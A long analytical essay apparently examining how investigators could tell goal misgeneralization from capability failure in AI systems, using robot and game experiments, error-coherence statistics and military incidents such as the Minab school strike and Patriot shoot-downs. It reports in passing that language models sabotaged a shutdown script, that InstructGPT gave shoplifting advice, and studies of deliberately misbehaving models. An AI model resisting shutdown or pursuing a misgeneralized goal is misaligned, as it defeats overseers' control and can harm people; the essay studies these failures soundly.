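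More variety did not always help. In a simulated version, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and success in mismatched tests fell to zero. Similarly, holding air-defense trials at ten sites instead of two would not help if every silent aircraft was hostile.

They also found that, as the training data improved, models stopped relying on the camera position before they learned the requested task. A retrained weapon might go through a similar stage, in which it no longer pursues the proxy but isn't yet competent at the intended goal. Its errors would then have a different cause from the errors that led to the retraining.

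In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to finding out why a system had failed. They tested six models in simulation by switching the positions of the requested object and another one. Five closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

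The models might have behaved this way because the familiar scene triggered a learned movement or because the object's name triggered a memorized location. To find out which, the researchers kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to the original task's location, so they were responding to the scene. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes, so they were responding to the name.

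Zhang and colleagues then examined the models' "attention", a measure of how strongly one part of the input draws on another. π0.5 and a related model, π0, usually made the same mistake, but attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position only in π0.5. This suggests that π0 could no longer find the named object.

The researchers blocked connections inside π0.5 to find out whether it was using what it had located. They counted only reaches that a memorized location could not explain, which reduced the 42 successes to 29. Blocking the route that links the instruction to the image cut successes from 29 to 0, while blocking a direct route from the instruction to the movement raised them to 64. The model was therefore using the object's visible position, but the direct route often overrode it. In the original scenes, the visible and memorized positions were the same, so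 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct route blocked. Tests in those scenes would not have revealed the conflict.

Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised the success rate on tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. By the brief-tuning definition, π0.5's error therefore looks more like goal misgeneralization and π0's more like a capability failure. But one could also say that π0.5 has the right goal and a false belief about where the object is, because it gives a memorized position more weight than the visible one. An engineer can repair the error without deciding which description is right, because the experiment identified the route that causes it.

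### Whether the examples are too simple

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that goals can misgeneralize to some degree but objects that many known examples depend on very simple systems. A language model trained on text about nearly every area of knowledge can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. Thorstad expects misgeneralization to become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments.

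The experiments partly support this. Placing the coin at random and adding a third object to the robot's table both worked by making the training data more varied. But a large dataset can still lack the right kind of variety. Xing and colleagues tested three robot models trained on a collection of more than a million episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection.

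Being able to explain a mistake does not necessarily prevent it. π0.5 could locate the object and still reach for the wrong place. Language-model agents may be harder to check than robot arms, because their tasks can involve many steps that each look reasonable. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for supervising a model's reasoning step by step comes mainly from mathematics. That evidence does not show that such supervision would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

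Thorstad mainly disputes the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, and no experiment described here comes close to showing that they will. But one small difference between the learned goal and the intended one is enough to cause a friendly-fire incident if it concerns which aircraft to shoot down. Many weapons also use narrow systems trained on narrow data, so the simplicity of the examples is a weaker objection in their case.

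A harder objection to answer is that researchers built the examples to show the effect. Shah and colleagues concede this for many of their own cases. Even in the case found "in the wild", the researchers paired the agent with a partner that always went the wrong way. No one knows how often the effect would occur in a weapon whose developers were trying to prevent it.

### What the experimenters had that a war lacks

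Every successful separation relied on knowing how the system had been trained. Without that knowledge, Shah and colleagues could not determine why InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting, even after asking one of its developers. This could be goal misgeneralization if the model's training had included few harmful questions. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. An army might have better records of how its air-defense system was trained, but if contractors retrained the system during the war, investigators would also have to establish which version fired.

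The experimenters could also change one thing at a time. When they made a wall in CoinRun permeable, the rest of the game stayed the same. In combat, the silent friendly aircraft may also be damaged, off its planned route and flying through jamming, and any of these could have affected the system's decision.

The researchers also knew the correct answer, because they knew which square held the cheese and had chosen cheese as the goal. An army will usually learn that it has shot down its own aircraft, but it may never learn what it hit over enemy territory. It can therefore miss errors there and end up with a misleading sample of the system's decisions.

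Telling the two failures apart also requires evidence about the relevant skill. When Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown values, it learned to ask for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was and then correctly answered 8, which showed that it could do the arithmetic. A successful interception shows that a battery can track and hit an aircraft, but not that it can recognize a friendly one without a transponder reply, which is the skill in question.

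Finally, the experimenters could reset the system and try again. They watched an agent reach the same kind of wall 114 times and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. After a battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, its commander will probably switch it off or restrict when it may fire. Any later error will occur under different rules, against different aircraft and perhaps with different software.

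## What repeated errors can show

A battery may shoot down several friendly aircraft before anyone connects the errors and restricts it. Several errors can show whether the system keeps making the same mistake, which a single error can't. A system that targets silent aircraft should keep hitting them, whereas a tracking fault that comes and goes should produce scattered errors.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) built a measure based on this contrast to study whether AI systems tend to fail by consistently pursuing an unintended goal or by acting erratically, without serving any goal.

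### Bias and variance

The method is to run one system on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual results spread around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

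At 0, the system makes the same error every time. At 1, all of its error comes from inconsistency.

Hägele and colleagues use several versions of this split. The one based on squared error, which they apply to coding tasks, is the easiest to work through for the air-defense battery. Suppose the same friendly aircraft approaches again and again under identical conditions, and the battery wrongly engages it in a fraction *p* of these encounters. A wrong engagement counts as 1 and holding fire, the right result, counts as 0. The average result is then *p*, so the squared bias is *p*². The error is the average squared distance from 0:

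p × 1² + (1 − p) × 0² = p

Subtracting *p*² from the error *p* leaves a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and dividing this by *p* gives an error-incoherence of 1 − *p*.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Squared bias | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For a single kind of encounter, error-incoherence gives no information beyond the error rate, because it equals 1 − p, the share of encounters the system gets right. It becomes useful with many kinds of encounter, where Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. Suppose friendly aircraft come in ten equally common types, and two batteries each wrongly engage 10% of all friendly aircraft. One battery always fires at one type and never at the others, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other fires at each type 10% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

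### Results from language models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They ran the tests in the summer of 2025, so the models are now well out of date. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, bugs to fix in real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

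Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had higher error-incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, in which case the effect would come from the questions rather than the models. Either way, the finding matters more for a planning tool that works through many steps than for a battery that makes one decision to fire.

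Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, though the trend was noisy. It did not rise in Llama 3. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

Even the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions may come partly from how it is measured. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) applied the original paper's code to invented answers. A system that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000 for error-incoherence, and one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. A question that a model always gets wrong adds bias but no variance, so the overall score can rise when a larger model answers such questions correctly.

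Graham and colleagues then reanalyzed the original data on the hardest questions with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. Larger models therefore seem to contradict themselves less, even if inconsistency makes up a larger share of their remaining errors. An investigator thus can't infer from high error-incoherence that a battery is erratic. For example, a battery that wrongly fires in only one of nine identical encounters has an error-incoherence of 8/9, or about 0.89.

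Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers from a model reduced variance and left bias unchanged. A battery that averaged several runs of its decision before launching might therefore avoid some scattered errors, but it would still make the consistent ones.

### Consistent errors without a wrong goal

Failures dominated by bias, which Hägele and colleagues describe as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective", can also occur when a system has the right objective. Suppose the battery's radar can't distinguish one type of friendly aircraft from an enemy type. The battery engages that type nearly every time, so *p* is close to 1 and error-incoherence is close to 0. Its goal is still to destroy hostile aircraft, and a better sensor would correct the error. A fixed false belief that silence means hostility would produce equally consistent errors.

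A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, makes the same objection to one of the paper's experiments. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers took as a sign that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. The post argues that the smallest networks had a large bias because they lacked ability, and that there is no evidence they were aiming at a different point. It adds that a broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent.

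In the comments below the post, one of the paper's authors agreed about the broken model but defended the measure, saying that a propensity is only a tendency to behave in a certain way and that a lack of ability could cause one. That is a reasonable defense of a measure of behavior, but it means the measure can't distinguish a capability failure from a wrong goal. Another reply from the team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

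Consistent errors are also common in systems with no apparent goal that the errors would serve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked language models factual questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. In larger models, inconsistent errors were much rarer, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. One possible cause, which they did not test, is that the models learned common misconceptions from their training data.

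If weapons follow the same pattern, better training will remove scattered errors first, and most of the remaining errors will be consistent for reasons unrelated to goals. Consistent errors would then be weaker evidence of a wrong goal in a well-trained system than in a poorly trained one.

### Inconsistent errors with a wrong goal

Inconsistent errors are some evidence that a system does not have the wrong goal. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually know which action served that goal best and would take it every time. The CoinRun agent that ran through the permeable wall in all 114 cases behaved like this.

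But a wrong goal can also produce scattered errors. Suppose the battery has one missile left and detects two silent aircraft, one hostile and one friendly. Hitting either one satisfies the goal of destroying silent aircraft, so a system with that goal may pick one at random. Over many such encounters, it hits the friendly aircraft half the time, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.5 even though the system always pursues silent aircraft.

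Graham and colleagues call this cause of inconsistency "indifference." They also point to ambiguity, where a system interprets unclear instructions differently on different occasions. In one earlier experiment, language models often sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. Other researchers found that this largely stopped when they clearly instructed the models to prioritize allowing the shutdown over finishing the task. A battery with an unclear order about silent aircraft might likewise fire on some days and hold fire on others, even if it were capable of following a clear order.

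A system may also vary its behavior for a good reason. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random, so that an opponent can't predict the next move. A battery short of missiles might fire at only some silent aircraft for that reason. A battery might also have both a capability failure and a wrong goal. If it targets every silent aircraft but loses track of half of them, the tracking fault will make it look erratic, and the wrong goal may go unnoticed.

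Bad training can damage a model's aims and skills together. Graham and colleagues asked 175 questions, 20 times each, of models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One model, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. It scored 78% on a mathematics test, compared with 94% for the model it was built from. Graham and colleagues question whether it is meaningful to say that such a model has a stable goal.

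*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistent errors have at least three causes. A model may lose track of information it had, fail to seek information it needed, or understand the situation and still choose badly because its values are wrong. The post predicts that the first is the most common, especially in long tasks, but presents no data. If all three occur, an investigator can't infer from inconsistent errors that a system's goal is sound.

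### How many encounters it would take

An investigator may still want to know how many errors would make a wrong goal probable. Bayes' rule gives an answer if the encounters are independent of one another under each explanation:

odds after *n* encounters = starting odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed behavior if the system has a wrong goal, divided by its probability if the system does not.

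Suppose the investigator starts with a 10% probability that the system has a wrong goal (odds of 1 to 9) and wants to reach 95% (odds of 19 to 1). The evidence must multiply the odds by 19 ÷ (1/9) = 171.

The most useful encounters are those in which a data link correctly reports that a silent aircraft is friendly and the investigator knows that the battery can use such reports. Suppose a system with the wrong goal fires in 80% of these encounters and a system without it fires in 20%. Each firing multiplies the odds of a wrong goal by 4. Three firings multiply the odds by 64, which is too little, but four multiply them by 256, which raises the probability to about 97%.

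Now suppose there is no data link, and the battery would fire 99% of the time with the wrong goal and 90% of the time without it. Each firing then favors a wrong goal by only 1.1 to 1. Since 1.1⁵³ is about 156 and 1.1⁵⁴ is about 172, the investigator needs 54 firings in a row. If the battery holds fire once, that result is ten times as likely without the wrong goal (10% against 1%), which cancels the evidence from about 24 firings. No army would knowingly let a battery fire on its own aircraft that many times to settle the question.

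The difference between 4 and 54 comes entirely from how well each encounter distinguishes the explanations, so a few diagnostic situations are more useful than a long record of ordinary ones. If both explanations predict the same behavior, the ratio is 1 and no number of encounters can distinguish them.

The calculation also treats all the other explanations as one, which can make a wrong goal look better supported than it is. Suppose the investigator initially assigns a 10% probability to a wrong goal, 10% to a fixed false belief that would cause exactly the same firings, and 80% to an occasional tracking fault. Repeated firings make the tracking fault less likely but support the wrong goal and the false belief equally, so the probability of a wrong goal rises toward 50% but never exceeds it.

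### Why the count fails in war

Hägele and colleagues could put the same question to a model 30 times, but no two encounters in a war are the same. Suppose equal numbers of silent friendly aircraft approach a battery from the east and the west, and it fires at all those from the east and none from the west. An investigator who doesn't know that direction matters will calculate an error-incoherence of 0.5, when the true figure is 0. A short record can have the opposite effect. A battery that fires at random half the time has a one in eight chance of firing in all of three encounters, and it would then look perfectly consistent.

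The enemy also influences which encounters occur. Twenty errors may all result from one trick the enemy keeps repeating, such as jamming transponders, in which case they are poor evidence of how the system behaves elsewhere. If the jamming also blocks the data link, the encounters that favored one explanation by 4 to 1 no longer occur, and only those that provide weaker evidence remain.

Software updates divide the record further. If a system were retrained overnight, as Maven was in Ukraine, 54 encounters could involve several versions of it. Combining the encounters means assuming that every version had the same goal, but starting a new count after each update discards evidence that may still be relevant, since a retrained system can keep part of an old goal.

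Unrecorded encounters can make the count worthless. When a battery doesn't fire on a silent friendly aircraft, probably nobody files a report. If only firings enter the record, every recorded encounter is a firing whatever the system's goal, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The investigator needs to know how many silent friendly aircraft passed the battery in total. With the 80% and 20% figures, four firings in five encounters favor a wrong goal by 64 to 1, but four firings in 40 encounters are overwhelming evidence against a wrong goal.

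Repeated errors by identical batteries may provide no more evidence than a single error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes earlier work showing that when institutions all use the same model, its errors are perfectly correlated across them. Suppose ten identical batteries receive the same radar picture of one silent friendly aircraft and all decide to fire. If the firings were independent and each favored a wrong goal over a capability failure by 4 to 1, together they would favor a wrong goal by more than a million to one. But if the copies always decide alike, the ten firings count as one observation and favor a wrong goal by only 4 to 1.

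Even a weak correlation between encounters matters when the count is long. By a rule of thumb from survey statistics, *n* observations with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, six encounters are equivalent to four independent ones, so the short count is still possible. But no number of encounters can be equivalent to more than 10 independent ones, so a count of 54 cannot be reached.

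Using separately developed systems doesn't fully solve this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. One closely related pair did so 97% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting a system's providers or model families may overstate its diversity.

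Tan and colleagues found less overlap. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently answered wrong. The results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second system may therefore catch many of the first one's errors, but its agreement with the first is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both may have made the same error.

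Software for missile defense provides a closer comparison. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers working separately wrote versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor, and many versions failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the new experiment produced 48 versions using 23 models, and these also had substantial failures in common.

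Systems can make the same errors without sharing a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more often than chance predicts if both succeed on easy cases and fail on hard ones. Two air-defense batteries may misidentify the same damaged aircraft simply because it is hard to identify.

An investigator could instead compare the battery's pattern of errors with that of a test system known to have a wrong goal. This takes far more data than most wars would provide. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines a standard score for how closely two classifiers' errors match, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. After 400 trials, the range of plausible scores was still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference earlier research found between humans and machines.

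## Evidence from combat incidents

Most investigations of a weapon's error begin with one incident. The investigator has to work from whatever evidence it left, because there is no test system for comparison and no series of similar encounters to count.

### What an error leaves behind

After an air-defense battery makes an error, its owners can usually examine its computers and logs because the battery is still intact, but a drone or cruise missile that explodes on impact generally destroys its computer. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified a US Tomahawk missile from its fragments after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The Trump administration had at first blamed Iranian forces, but Iran has no Tomahawks. The fragments therefore helped settle whose missile it was, though they can't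 show why a person or software chose the school.

A weapon could transmit a record of its decisions before impact, but jamming may block the transmission, and a drone built to resist jamming may have no transmitter. Any wreckage that survives usually lands on the enemy's side. The enemy may have the weapon's computer while the developer has the training data, the scoring code and any document that states the intended goal. Investigators generally need evidence from both sides to tell whether the weapon had the wrong goal or lacked skill, and two armies at war won't share it.

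Secrecy further limits the evidence from combat incidents. The US Army has not published its nearly 400-page report on an Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on March 1, 2026. The copy described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* was heavily redacted, and more than 50 pages were entirely blank, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). In that case a radar missed a drone, which raises no dispute about goals. An army has more reason to withhold a report on how its own software picks targets.

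There are also few people to investigate. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%, Military Times reports, citing Politico. He also cut the civilian casualty assessment team at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. At one working day per target, one person would need about four years to review them. Even a full team would mainly establish who died and how. Finding out what goal the software was pursuing would also take engineers with access to it.

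### The drone at the gas station

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe the drone picked its final target without human involvement. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, operators had directed it to that station, and its developers had trained it to recognize propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

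The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, and the drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, so a pilot was probably not steering it. This doesn't show that the drone selected a target, because a drone flying to a preset point by comparing the ground with stored images would also transmit no radio signals.

Even the statement that the drone "failed to get around" a building depends on knowing where it was going. A witness would have seen a drone approach a building and explode, which could also have happened if the drone had mistaken the building for its target.

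The rest comes from a small Nvidia computer that sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials say it was not encrypted, so experts could view the stored images of terrain and read code that showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to attack. The code only somewhat narrows the possibilities.

| Explanation | Fits the flight? | Fits code that lists propane tanks? |
|---|---|---|
| It headed for the tanks and could not avoid the building | Yes | Yes |
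| It mistook the building for a tank | Yes | Yes |
| It had learned to seek something that usually appears beside tanks | Yes | Yes |
| It flew to a preset point and selected nothing | Yes | Poorly |

The list of target types suggests that the drone selected targets, since it would otherwise have little use for the list. The other explanations remain possible because the list records what the developers wanted the drone to find, and the network may have learned to find something else. For example, if nearly every tank in its training pictures stood near the roof of a gas station, the network could have learned to look for the roof. Experts might discover this by running the recovered software on new pictures.

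It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials told the Times that they had read the computer of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but Meduza points out that the Times article doesn't show that drone's wreckage. The reporters saw and photographed the remains of two others. Some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, which makes them good evidence about the drone model. They are weaker evidence about one particular drone, because Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May and may have changed the software between flights.

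Most likely, the drone headed for the propane tanks but couldn't steer past an obstacle, which would be a capability failure. That would explain why it missed the tanks, but not really why people died. Its operators had sent explosives to a gas station, and a direct hit on the tanks could have killed as many people or more. If the operators accepted such deaths beforehand, the harm did not depart from what they intended, and a more capable drone might have made it worse.

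### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Early reports put the death toll at 168 or more. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that more than 150 people had died, including at least 123 children. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

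The Pentagon has been investigating the strike since March. In October an official said the inquiry was continuing and there were "no updates to announce at this time." Other officials told reporters that it had been nearly complete for months and that the Pentagon's leaders wanted to hold the report until after the November elections. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon delayed a separate intelligence review. As of September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Nearly everything known about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

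They agree that the data were out of date. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed it as a military site. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a software tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

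The age of the images, reportedly seven years, can't be the whole explanation, because a wall had separated the school from the base by 2016 and images from about 2019 should have shown it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) adds that a playground and sports markings were visible years before the attack. Apparently, either nobody compared the images with the label, or the conclusion of anyone who did never reached the database.

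In March, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, pointing to the old data people had fed into Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had also found too much reliance on AI. Maven had helped staff cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, summarizing Bloomberg's account, reports that the school entered Maven still labeled as military and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

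Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. No one from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the attack. It is unclear whether CENTCOM used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

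David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since a person can approve a target because software recommended it. The accounts differ mainly over who was supposed to catch the error. If Maven was meant to check old intelligence, it failed at part of its task, but if it was meant only to organize and rank what the databases contained, the staff relied on a check that did not exist. A specification written before the war could settle this, but none is public.

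### Bad input as a third explanation

Suppose a targeting tool receives a record that wrongly labels a building a naval facility, and it recommends a strike. Its designers would have wanted this recommendation if the label were true. The tool can rank military sites well and is pursuing the intended goal, so its error is not goal misgeneralization.

This case is also not a typical capability failure. The record was out of date because the site had changed, but it looked like thousands of accurate records, and processing it required no skill that the tool lacked. Nor did the tool make a false-belief error, in which a system misjudges its evidence, because it interpreted the false record correctly.

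Putting this case in a separate category is more useful for deciding what to repair. Retraining the tool to rank military sites better would have left the school on the list, whereas correcting one database entry would probably have removed it. The term "capability failure" could be stretched to cover the case, since Shah and colleagues treat missing information as a lack of capability, and the targeting process as a whole, including its databases and staff, lacked information it needed.

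The three explanations differ in what information the tool had and what it could do with that information. For the wrong goal, the table below uses an invented example in which the tool has learned to favor any large building near a base.

| Explanation | Evidence of a school reached the tool? | Tool could use that evidence? | Likely effect of correcting the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input | No | Yes | Drops the school |
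| Capability failure | Yes | No | Drops the school if it can use the new label |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | Yes | May still recommend the school |

Public reports suggest that bad input was the cause, because the analyst's note was in an unconnected tool, but a capability failure could also have contributed. Maven draws on more than 150 kinds of data, and if one of them showed the playground, the software may have failed to detect the conflict with the label. Palantir later added a feature that rechecks intelligence for such conflicts, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some. The check was therefore feasible, but the earlier version may not have been meant to perform it.

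Newer images might not have been enough either. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of trials that used photographs from 2024 and 2025. The test cannot show what happened in February.

The public evidence does not suggest that Maven was pursuing a goal of its own, but that evidence was very unlikely to reveal such a goal, because a tool that favored buildings near bases would have recommended the same school.

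### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Official inquiries give a much fuller account of two shoot-downs by Patriot, an American air-defense system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 22, a battery destroyed a British Tornado over Kuwait as it descended toward its base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The incident closely resembles the invented air-defense example in that the aircraft was friendly and its transponder did not reply.

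Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It used human-programmed criteria covering an object's flight profile and whether it replied to an identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

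The investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. They found that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. They also found that the battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The inquiry named eight contributory factors.

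Because investigators knew the rules the software followed, they could conclude what would have prevented the shot. An encrypted reply from the transponder would have stopped the software from classifying the aircraft as a missile. If the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

Goal misgeneralization is also a poor description of the error, because the software applied the criteria people had chosen, as written. Those criteria were too broad for a war in which the likely Iraqi threats were known. If a network had learned the same pattern from trials, investigators would have had no list of criteria to read, and they could not have told from the recorder, the wreckage and the witnesses whether the error came from a false belief or a wrong goal.

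Even with good evidence, the American and British inquiries emphasized different causes. CENTCOM's inquiry blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of several factors. The two countries were close allies and wanted to cooperate, but the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes part of a 12-month delay to difficulty in getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use.

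On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the headquarters it notified then wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track. The headquarters was supposed to provide a check, but it repeated the battery's error.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure," but it could still identify general weaknesses. The identification system worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot also operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, but in this war it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more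 than 4,000 for each missile.

This kind of change in frequency makes a recognizer's alarms less reliable. The Board estimated that the approximately 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the chance of a fatal mistake were one in a million, two million observations would be expected to produce two shoot-downs, so a wrong goal is not needed to explain them.

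### Friendly fire in the Iran war

Official accounts of friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war contain much less information. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on March 2, local time, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

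At first it was not clear what weapon had fired. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter and reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was suspected instead. In May the Congressional Research Service, which works from public sources, also named a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Military Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026).

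The difference matters because Patriot's software classifies what its radar tracks, while an F/A-18 has a pilot. If the F/A-18 account is correct, the incident probably provides no evidence about an AI system's goals, and anyone who counted it in March as an error by automated air defense misclassified it. According to Financial Express' *US Iran war losses*, an October update from the research service still called it an "apparent" friendly-fire incident and did not explain the mistake.

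On December 4 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary finding, which Slayton quotes, was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft." It is unclear from this wording whether a pilot, a sensor or software caused the error. A full investigation is under way.

In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 for a cruise missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Seck reports that the data link between ships and aircraft had been degraded for weeks and that the ship's identification system had unrepaired faults. The Navy's completed inquiry also blamed poor joint training and a crew that did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. The captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to findings quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could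 have been 'catastrophic'*.

Investigators could safely assume that an American captain wanted to protect American pilots. They have no equally safe assumption about a trained network.

### Totals of civilian harm in Somalia

Since individual strikes leave so little evidence, a researcher might look instead at whether civilian harm rose or fell after an army adopted AI. Shabibi (2026) did this for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars. The American military introduced Maven's recognition algorithms there in December 2017, after more than a decade of covert raids and drone strikes. The study found that civilian harm rose afterwards, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

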